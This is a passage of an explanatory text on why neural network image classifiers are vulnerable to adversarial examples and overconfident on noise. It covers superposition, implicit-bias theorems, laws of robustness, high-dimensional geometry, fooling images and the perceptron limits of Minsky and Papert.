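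In the control experiments, when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no mistakes. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes increased. When the experimenters forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. These experiments establish that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples in a network with too few dimensions, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary.

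In the same task, how often attacks transferred between networks depended on how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one fooled another. When evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. With an intermediate pattern of correlation, 33% transferred. Real images contain many such correlations, so separately trained networks may share overlaps for the same reason.

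Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, just before the network scores the classes. They measured how far each attack pushed the network towards classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Penalising large weights more strongly, without adding a narrow layer, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, because the network then used fewer of its dimensions.

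Widening the final layer of these transformers from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but Shi and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat at every width. If overlap at this layer were the main cause of vulnerability, the wider layer should have made the network much harder to fool, so most of the weakness must come from elsewhere. Features may also overlap in earlier layers, but Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results there.

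## What training, network size and high dimension rule out

The theorems about random networks describe the weights before training, while other theorems describe where training can end and what it can never achieve. Gradient methods can end at a fragile network even when a robust one of the same form exists. A network with few units can fit noisy labels only if its output changes sharply somewhere. In high dimensions, if the data spread evenly in all directions, most inputs lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong, provided it makes any errors at all. Each result rests on its own assumptions, and nobody has shown that photographs meet them.

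### How training can end at a fragile network

For a linear classifier, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin. Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the parameters approach the direction of a stationary point of a constrained problem, which is to minimise the sum of the squared parameters while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. At a stationary point, no small adjustment brings a first-order improvement, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

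In a linear classifier without a bias, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of w, so for a given score, smaller parameters mean a more distant boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that small parameters and a distant boundary can conflict in a two-layer network. Its example works for any even number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, there are 10,000 training examples, and example i has the value 100 in position i and zero everywhere else. The first half have the label +1 and the second half −1. Each network has one unit per example and adds or subtracts that unit's output according to the example's label.

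| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| What unit i computes | ReLU(0.02xᵢ − 1) | ReLU(0.01xᵢ) |
| Score of each training example | +1 or −1, all correct | +1 or −1, all correct |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Length of change that reverses a decision | More than 50 | 2.8 is enough |

In the fragile network, every unit except the example's own is exactly at its threshold. An attacker can reverse a positive example by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 inputs that belong to negative examples. Each corresponding unit then outputs 0.0004, and together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.8, while the example has a length of 100. In the robust network, the bias of −1 keeps these units switched off, so the same change has no effect. But the biases add 10,000 to the sum of squares, so the robust network is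 a worse solution to the problem that gradient flow tends to solve.

To establish where training ends, Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point is fragile when the training examples are few, equal in length and nearly perpendicular to one another. With d inputs and m examples, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) reverses the decision on every training example, if each class makes up a fixed share of the examples. A robust network that fits the same examples can withstand changes of length proportional to √d. The result holds for any width of the trained network and any starting weights.

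The damaging change is a multiple of the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A linear classifier that starts from zero takes its first step of gradient descent in the same direction. Since the direction depends only on the data, the same change fools every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach, which may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

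The theorem covers only very small training sets, up to roughly √d examples if the inputs point in random directions. The 28 training images in the previous section came from this limit. Experiments suggest that the effect extends to larger sets. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with up to 1,000 dimensions and up to about 31,600 examples. A change in a single direction still reversed the decision on at least 92% of the training examples, those with the lowest scores, and the change was much shorter than √d. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The labels were random, so the networks could not learn anything that applied to new inputs.

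### The same result for new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to inputs the network has not seen. The data form k bell-shaped clusters, each with its own label, whose centres have length √d and lie nearly at right angles to one another. The training set needs at least k·(ln d)² examples and can be much larger than d.

Under these conditions, a trained two-layer network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more parameters than training examples. But a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) reverses nearly all of those decisions, and this change is the same for every input except for its sign. Yet a network with one unit per cluster can classify the data equally well and withstand any change shorter than √d/8.

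The difference is how many clusters affect the score near a given input. In the robust network, an input usually activates only the unit for its own cluster, so the slope of the score there is about 4/√d however many clusters exist. A linear classifier that sums all the cluster centres, signed by their labels, also classifies these data well, but its score depends on all k cluster directions at once, so its slope is about √(k/d). Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, though not linear, is also sensitive to every cluster. Their proof supports part of the linear explanation, but only for data that a linear classifier can separate.

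The result also shows that a classifier in this setting can be accurate on new inputs without being fragile. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is as accurate as the network, and fooling it takes a change proportional to √d.

Even for clustered data, robustness depends on the network's design. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust solutions for such data when the units use a polynomial version of the ReLU. The fragility theorems therefore apply to particular combinations of network, loss and data, not to gradient methods in general.

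### When the destination is right but the approach is slow

Gradient flow describes where training goes if it runs forever. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied how quickly ordinary gradient descent gets there, in a case where the destination is the best possible boundary. The network has one input x and two ReLU units:

score = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The training set contains only the points −1 and +1, labelled with their own signs. The best boundary is at zero, which gives both points a margin of 1.

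After enough steps, each unit responds to only one of the two points, and the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary therefore approaches zero only in proportion to 1/ln t, for almost every starting point from which the network classifies both examples correctly. Soudry and colleagues had found the same rate for linear classifiers. The new proof shows that the network's biases do not move the boundary into place any faster in this case, though in principle they could have.

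A common starting scheme sets the biases to zero and the weights randomly, which puts the boundary exactly where it should be. Training moves the boundary away, because the two units start with unequal weights and change at different rates, and then slowly brings it back. In about 10% of successful runs, the numerator ends up at 1 or more. The denominator must then reach at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of zero, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

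However, the practical loss in this example is small. With the step size that Smorodinsky and colleagues used in their simulations, a run with a numerator of 1 has a denominator of about 12 after a million steps, which puts the boundary about 0.08 from the centre. The smaller margin is still 92% of the best possible. Slow convergence keeps training from reaching the optimum but does not make this network easy to fool. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only two units and two examples.

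### How many units a gentle network needs

Other theorems apply to every network of a given size, however it was trained. Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If an input has a score of 1 and the Lipschitz constant is L, no change to the input smaller than 1/L can reverse the decision.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a small network cannot fit data without a large Lipschitz constant. If a two-layer network with m units fits n typical data points with random labels, they proposed, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

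√(n/m).

A network whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the data grow would thus need about one unit per data point, whereas fitting the data takes only about one unit per d points, where d is the number of inputs per example. For 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each, about 77 units could be enough to fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant would then be at least of order √(60,000/77), or about 28. The constants in these statements are unknown, so the figures show only how the requirement scales.

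*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for two-layer networks with bounded weights. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) then proved a version for almost any kind of model. If the model has p parameters of bounded size, fitting n noisy labels requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p), apart from logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so the bound is again √(n/m).

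With labels of +1 and −1 chosen at random, the core of the proof is a count.

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before anyone draws the data. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value at nearly all inputs. It can therefore be close to +1 often or close to −1 often, but not both. The rarer of the two has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n labels call for the rarer value. The chance that this function fits all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²), apart from constants in the exponent.
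3. If there are N different functions to choose from, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p bounded parameters offers infinitely many functions, but a finite list approximates them all, and the logarithm of its length is roughly p. A fit is therefore likely only if p is at least about nd/L², so L is at least about √(nd/p).

### The proof for weights of any size

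The fourth step fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because then no finite list of parameter settings comes close to every possible setting. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) removes the limit on the weights for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. The proof lists the functions the network can compute instead of the weights that produce them.

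Shmalo first rewrites the network so that each kink, a hyperplane where the slope changes because a unit switches on or off, appears once:

f(x) = v·x + c + α₁ReLU(u₁·x − t₁) + α₂ReLU(u₂·x − t₂) + …

Each direction uⱼ has length 1, and no two kinks share a hyperplane. If two units in the original network share a hyperplane and have strengths of 1,000,000 and −999,999, they merge into a single kink of strength 1.

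For data inside a ball, the Lipschitz constant L then limits every kink.

1. Choose a point on the hyperplane of kink j that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists, because the other hyperplanes cross this one only in sets of lower dimension, which cannot cover it.
2. Close to that point, every other unit is either switched off or linear, so only unit j can bend the output.
3. Cross the hyperplane at right angles. If the slope on one side is β, the slope on the other is β + αⱼ.
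4. Both slopes must lie between −L and L. Their difference αⱼ is therefore at most 2L in size.

This limit also holds for two very large kinks on almost the same hyperplane. They cancel on either side of the thin gap between them, but the output is very steep inside it, which makes L large. The limits on the kinks also limit the linear part v·x + c. A finite list then covers all the functions with a given Lipschitz constant, and the counting argument applies as before. The resulting lower bound on L is √(n/m) divided by the square root of a logarithm, up to a constant that depends on how closely the network fits the labels.

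The bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, so adding units that repeat existing kinks does not help. For points on a sphere, the bound takes a slightly different form and requires at least three dimensions, because a kink on a circle consists of only two points and other kinks can cancel it.

The proof does not carry over to smooth activations. If two smooth units are nearly identical, with a small gap η between their thresholds, their difference divided by η can change slowly with the input even though each unit has strength 1/η. Shmalo proves the conjecture for networks with a single unit and any Lipschitz activation. The general case is still open, and so is whether the logarithm is necessary.

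### Why a third layer breaks the law

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law fails for three-layer networks with weights of unlimited size, which can fit noisy data with a Lipschitz constant far below √(nd/p). By the counting argument, the law would hold if a list of about e^p functions covered all the gentle networks with p parameters. Because the law fails, unlimited weights must let a three-layer network compute far more distinguishable gentle functions than its number of parameters suggests. The limit on kinks prevents this in two-layer networks.

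This exception matters more for theory than for practice, because the universal law holds at any depth when the weights are of moderate size. The law also rules out the shortcut of training a large robust network and then training a small one to imitate it. Unless the large network is exponentially large, the small one gains at most a logarithmic factor.

### What the size law says about real classifiers

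Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits. Networks trained to resist attacks became accurate under attack with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. If the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, the law predicts that about 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated that 10 to 100 billion are needed, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They called these comparisons highly speculative. The effective dimension is a guess, the experiments used the maximum norm, and the law concerns fit to training labels, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images.

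The law also requires some noise in the labels. Without it, a small model might contain a smooth function that classifies everything correctly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the few per cent of difficult cases as the noise. If training stops before the network fits those cases, the law does not apply.

The first step of the count also requires that, on the data, the values of a gentle function cluster as tightly as a bell curve. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, November 2026) proves the same bound for some data with heavier tails, provided that a measure of the model's complexity is at most 61 times the number of examples. This measure is always larger than the number of parameters, and a gentle network needs about nd parameters, so the condition excludes such networks whenever d is above 61. For models above the limit, Peter's guarantee is weaker, and for some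 data this weakening is unavoidable.

Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the clustering condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For data in any bounded region and parameters of moderate size, they proved a bound of √(n/p), without the factor d. Their second bound, n^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this is only about 1.01, so the bound is weak for images.

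Even where the law applies, a large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A small network could therefore have the large Lipschitz constant the law requires and still be hard to fool at most inputs.

A large network does not automatically learn a gently sloping function either. Shmalo trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions with random labels, and penalised steepness during training.

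| Units | Steepest slope found | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

Using sixteen times as many units made the network only slightly less sensitive to changes in its input. Shmalo shows that when n data points are far enough apart, a network with 2n units can fit them with a Lipschitz constant below 5, however large n is. The construction places a small bump around each point. A large enough network can therefore fit the data without being highly sensitive, but training may not produce such a fit, as the theorem of Frei and colleagues shows for networks of any width.

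### Why a small error region can be close to everything

The remaining limit concerns only the data. A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions typically has coordinates of about 1/√d, which is also why random noise is so much weaker than a chosen change. In 500 dimensions this is 0.045, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Because of this effect, which mathematicians call concentration of measure, a gentle function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, as the size law requires.

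High dimension also brings rare errors close to ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier errs only on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the unit sphere. In three dimensions, the cap begins at a height of 0.98, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, it begins at a height of about 0.10, and half of the sphere lies within about 0.10 of the cap.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested how high dimension affects trained networks. Their inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

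They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, but moved each input only along its own sphere, so the correct answer could not change. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 away from the starting points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

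These adversarial examples lie among the data, whereas those that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe lie slightly off it. A test set drawn from the sphere could have included them, but they are too rare to appear in 20 million samples.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this problem. Among all error regions that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap is on average the farthest from a random point. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about z/√d, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of one in ten million, z is 5.2 and the limit is 0.23. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit for their error rates, so rearranging the same number of errors would hardly have increased the average distance.

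The theorem assumes that a classifier makes errors but does not show that it must. In the same study, a network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data. With only a million training examples, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes, too far out on some and too far in on others. Although these deviations cancelled for typical inputs, an attacker could cause an error by moving along the faulty axes. Even when the network started with a perfect boundary, adversarial examples had appeared after 1,000 training steps, while the average loss kept falling.

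### Why a halfspace is the hardest error region to reach

A similar result holds when the d inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, is then the hardest error region to reach among those of equal probability. Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirelson, proved this in the 1970s. It follows from the result for caps.

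1. Take a sphere of radius √D in a space with a very large number of dimensions D, and look only at the first d coordinates of a random point on it. As D grows, these coordinates come to vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Any error region in the bell-shaped data then corresponds to a region of the sphere with the same probability. A halfspace corresponds to a cap.
3. On the sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. Ignoring the other coordinates can only shorten distances, so every region in the bell-shaped data has at least as many inputs nearby as a halfspace of equal probability.

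Suppose a classifier's errors form a halfspace, the inputs whose first value exceeds 2.33, which has probability 1%. An input with first value x₁ is either already an error or lies 2.33 − x₁ from the error region. Half of all inputs have x₁ of zero or more, so half lie within 2.33 of an error. For any other error region of probability 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within that distance.

In 784 dimensions a typical input has length √784 = 28, so a distance of 2.33 is about 8% of its length. A change of that size, spread evenly across all 784 values, shifts each one by 0.083, a twelfth of its standard deviation. The distance grows only slowly as the error rate falls.

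| Error rate | Half of inputs lie within | Share of a typical input's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 11% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 17% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 21% |

These are the best cases, and a badly shaped error region can lie much closer. A flat boundary therefore gives the most protection for a given error rate on such data. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise, uses a closely related calculation.

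### Why the limit may not bind for images

Real images vary more in some directions than in others. Handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in many others, and an error region far out in a direction of high variation can be much farther from most images. Gilmer and colleagues built a halfspace of this kind that contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Its errors were about five times closer than they had to be at a similar error rate, so high dimension alone does not explain its weakness.

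The shape of the data can also make a classifier easier to fool. Another halfspace, placed across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of them, but the digits were on average 0.084 away from it. Tanay and Griffin's boundaries leaned towards such directions.

If the classes are well separated, some classifiers avoid the problem entirely. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that copying the label of the nearest training example is robust if the examples cover each class's surface densely enough. The number of examples required depends on the dimension of that surface rather than on the number of pixels, but it may still be impractically large for a complicated surface.

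Human perception is another reason to doubt that adversarial examples are inevitable. The theorem holds for any way of classifying inputs, including human judgement. If photographs filled their space as evenly as bell-shaped data, and a person misjudged 1% of them, about half of all photographs would be close to one that the person misjudged. Yet people easily read digits altered enough to fool a network almost every time. Either images are distributed differently or people make far fewer mistakes of the relevant kind, and in both cases a classifier could do better than current networks.

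This evidence is limited because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement and use it to search for the most damaging change. People are also right by definition when the correct answer is whatever they say. The comparison is fair only when the correct answer is established independently of people's judgements, such as by a record of which object was in front of the camera.

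## Mistakes a person can see at once

The theorems about high dimension concern errors on inputs close to ordinary ones. A weighted-threshold classifier also makes errors on inputs far from ordinary ones, such as noise, faulty readings and images that depict nothing, and a person can usually see these errors at once. The weighted sum again causes them, because it keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary, even where there are no training examples.

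### Why confidence grows with distance

Multiplying an input x by a number α changes the score from w·x + b to α(w·x) + b. Unless w·x is zero, the score grows in size without limit as α grows, and the probability in logistic regression approaches 0 or 1. This is why the fire alarm with the broken smoke sensor gave a probability of fire so close to 1.

Hidden layers do not remove the problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost every straight line out from the origin. The proof relies on the network being piecewise linear.

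1. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions. Each is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.
2. A straight line therefore cannot leave a region and come back. After a finite number of crossings, it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the score of class k at the input αx is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest vₖ·x eventually takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
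4. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1. With two classes, a lead of 10 already gives 99.995%.

The theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in the region, and training would hardly ever produce identical weights. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but it only moves the problem further out.

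A radial-basis network behaves differently because its scores fade with distance from the training examples. Each example contributes an amount proportional to e^(−γr²), where r is the distance from the input to that example and γ sets how fast it fades. Far from all the examples, every class has a score near zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give the distance at which this happens. With ten classes, γ = 1, and class weights that differ by at most 10 in total, every probability is within one percentage point of 10% once the nearest training example is more than 2.2 away.

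The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. To see how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing constants until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median constant was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped every pixel to the valid range. At a constant of 8.1, this leaves about seven in eight values at full brightness. Both networks still labeled about 99% of these images with over 95% confidence.

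### Digit classifiers and random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a simpler test in 2014. They made 10,000 noise images of 784 pixels each, drawing each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gave them to classifiers trained on handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
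|---|---|---|
| Deep maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same kind of network, with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | 0% | none |

Random noise produces confident answers because the noise vector is long, even though its direction is a weak way to push an input across a boundary. With 784 pixels of unit variance, its length is about √784 = 28, and the image's score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖. In a two-class logistic regression with no bias and weights of length 5, about two-thirds of noise images would get one label or the other with at least 90% confidence.

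The test exaggerates the problem for real cameras and scanners, because about two-thirds of the pixel values in this noise lie outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise within that range, and average confidence was only 46% for their digit network but 82.5% for their CIFAR-10 network. When they searched for the most damaging change of up to 0.3 per pixel, both averages rose to 100%, although the altered images still looked like noise.

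The false positives were spread very unevenly across the classes. The deep network in the 2014 test labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. A network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled about half of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars or ships. Goodfellow and colleagues could still get a label they chose by moving the noise one gradient step towards it. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, but 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class.

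They also trained a maxout network to reject noise. It then made no errors on plain noise, but noise altered by a single gradient step still fooled it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability at the worst point they could find near each noise image. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on attacked noise from 100% to 11%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network had learned to reject noise, but its average confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of unfamiliar objects from another collection, CIFAR-100.

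Another approach gives the classifier an extra class for inputs that don't belong to any of the others. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually outweighs all the others as an input moves farther from that data.

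### Fooling images

Noise that gets some label is easy to find. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to find an image for each class that a network would confidently label as that class. They had hoped the results would be recognisable pictures.

The search imitates evolution. It stores the best image found so far for each class, picks one of them at random, makes random changes to it and runs the network on the result. If the new image gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. The search needs the network's outputs but not its gradients.

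Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the first, each pixel could change separately. In the second, a small formula calculated each pixel from its position, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition.

| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
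| Handwritten digits | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images for digits looked nothing like digits. The separate-pixel search failed for most of the photograph network's classes, but for 45 classes it found images that looked like static and that the network still classified with at least 99% confidence.

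Many of the regular patterns contained a fragment of the object the network named. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A person told the label can often see where it came from, but would not have guessed it. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network responds more to parts of objects than to their overall arrangement, since a real photograph rarely contains so many rows of buttons.

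Goodfellow and colleagues thought the evolutionary search was unnecessary, at least for smaller tasks, because random noise and a gradient step are enough to produce fooling images. They attributed the striking geometry of the evolved images to the formulas used to draw them, not to anything special about the shapes. This is a fair objection to treating the images as pictures of what the network has learned, but it does not explain why removing repeated parts lowered the network's confidence.

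Fooling images transfer only partly between networks. When two networks that classify photographs differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them. For two networks of different designs, the figure was about 19%. When three networks were averaged, the search still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. For a network trained on digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on photographs, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula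 in the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method.

Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier gives each class a region much larger than its training examples fill. A classifier that only has to separate its classes must assign every possible input to one of them. A flat boundary between two classes gives each one half of the input space, however little of it the training examples fill. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of how probable each input is could reject inputs unlike the training examples. Hein and colleagues point to later reports that such models can also rate unrelated images as highly probable.

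### Destroyed images that keep their label

A classifier can also give the original label to a picture that no longer shows anything. In a linear classifier, any change at right angles to the weight vector leaves the score unchanged. The fire alarm gives readings of (2, 1, 1) and (12, 21, 1) the same score of 2, because the extra humidity in the second cancels the extra smoke. An image of 10,000 pixels has 9,999 independent directions of this kind, so it can change enormously and keep its label.

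Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced such images for deep networks by reversing the usual attack. The method keeps the original label while moving the image at least a minimum distance from the original photograph, whereas the usual attack seeks a wrong label within a maximum distance. Each step changes the image to make the original label more likely. If the result is closer than the minimum distance, the method pushes it back out to that distance.

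On CIFAR-10, changes with a Euclidean length of 16, typically about 0.29 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, turned photographs into coloured noise. The network still gave the original label with almost 100% confidence. Borji kept only the images whose label had not changed, so a score of 100% was guaranteed, but the attack succeeded nearly every time, so this selection can have removed very few images.

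In a pilot study, five people gave 260 usable judgements. They saw the altered images and also photographs with random noise of the same length.

| Length of the change | People correct, altered images | People correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% |

At the two largest sizes, people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. The gap between people and the network is wide enough to be credible even with only five people, although the last row is based on just twelve judgements of altered images and its 95% interval is 0 to 25%. The pilot is too small to show whether the altered images are easier or harder for people than random noise.

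For that comparison Borji used other computer models in place of people, so the results, which were mixed, are weak evidence about human vision. At a length of 16, a second network recognised 48.5% of the altered CIFAR-10 images but only 14.5% of the noisy ones, so the alterations had preserved something that another network could use. On larger photographs, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scored only 33% on the altered images but 61% on the noisy ones.

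A monitor that checks only confidence misses these images. In Borji's tests, two detectors that used the network's outputs flagged none of them. A third measured how far the network's internal activity was from its usual range and flagged all of them, until the attack also accounted for that distance. The detection rate then fell to zero, and the attack remained just as effective. Training the network on ordinary adversarial examples made no difference either.

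Whether the classifier is wrong to keep its label after the image is altered depends on the task. The label matches the photograph that Borji started with, but someone who sees only the altered image has no grounds for any label. By that standard, the altered image is a rubbish input, and a confident answer is wrong even if it names the original object.

### What a limited view cannot settle

Some visible mistakes come from what a classifier is able to compute at all, and more training cannot remove them. The smallest case is exclusive-or, where two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A weighted-threshold classifier would need to meet four conditions:

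- for (0, 0), b ≤ 0;
- for (1, 0), w₁ + b > 0;
- for (0, 1), w₂ + b > 0;
- for (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so any single unit gets at least one of the four cases wrong. Two hidden units are enough to get all four right, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs in order.

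In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied a richer machine. Each unit in its first layer can compute any function of a small part of a black-and-white picture, and a weighted threshold combines the units' outputs. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture the units must take as input.

One of their results concerns parity, which is whether the number of black pixels is odd. For two pixels, parity is the same as exclusive-or. The result applies to a machine that answers correctly for every picture of n pixels and in which no unit depends on more than k of them.

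1. Rearranging the pixels does not change the right answer. The average of the machine's scores over all rearrangements therefore also has the right sign, and it depends only on the number of black pixels, m.
2. A unit that depends on at most k pixels contributes a polynomial in m of degree at most k to this average. For example, the number of pairs of black pixels is m(m − 1)/2, which has degree 2.
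3. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer switches n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times.
4. Hence k is at least n, and some unit must depend on every pixel.

Minsky and Papert also showed that such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is connected (all in one piece) if each of its units takes input from only a small patch. Consider a figure made of four long parallel lines, joined in pairs at each end in one of two ways: the top two together and the bottom two together, or the outer two together and the inner two together. The figure is two separate loops if both ends are joined the same way and a single loop if they are joined differently, so determining whether it is connected requires computing exclusive-or again.

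When the lines are longer than any unit's patch, no patch covers both ends. The score is then a constant plus a part that depends only on the left end and a part that depends only on the right end. The scores of the two connected figures therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the two disconnected ones. To classify all four correctly, the perceptron would have to score both connected figures above the threshold and both disconnected ones at or below it, which is impossible when the totals are equal.

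The limit applies to units with a restricted view and a single weighted sum on top. Networks with more layers can combine distant parts of a picture in stages, and Rosenblatt had already proved that a perceptron with unlimited hidden units can solve any classification problem. The "remote control" made of endless buttons shows a loosely related weakness, in which local evidence adds up even though the whole picture makes no sense.

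People see at a glance whether a simple figure is in one piece, so a machine's mistake on the four lines would look absurd. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows a harder case, with spirals that look alike but differ in whether they are connected. Most people can't see this difference at a glance and have to trace the lines, but a person can notice the difficulty and take longer.

### Visible patterns in the physical world

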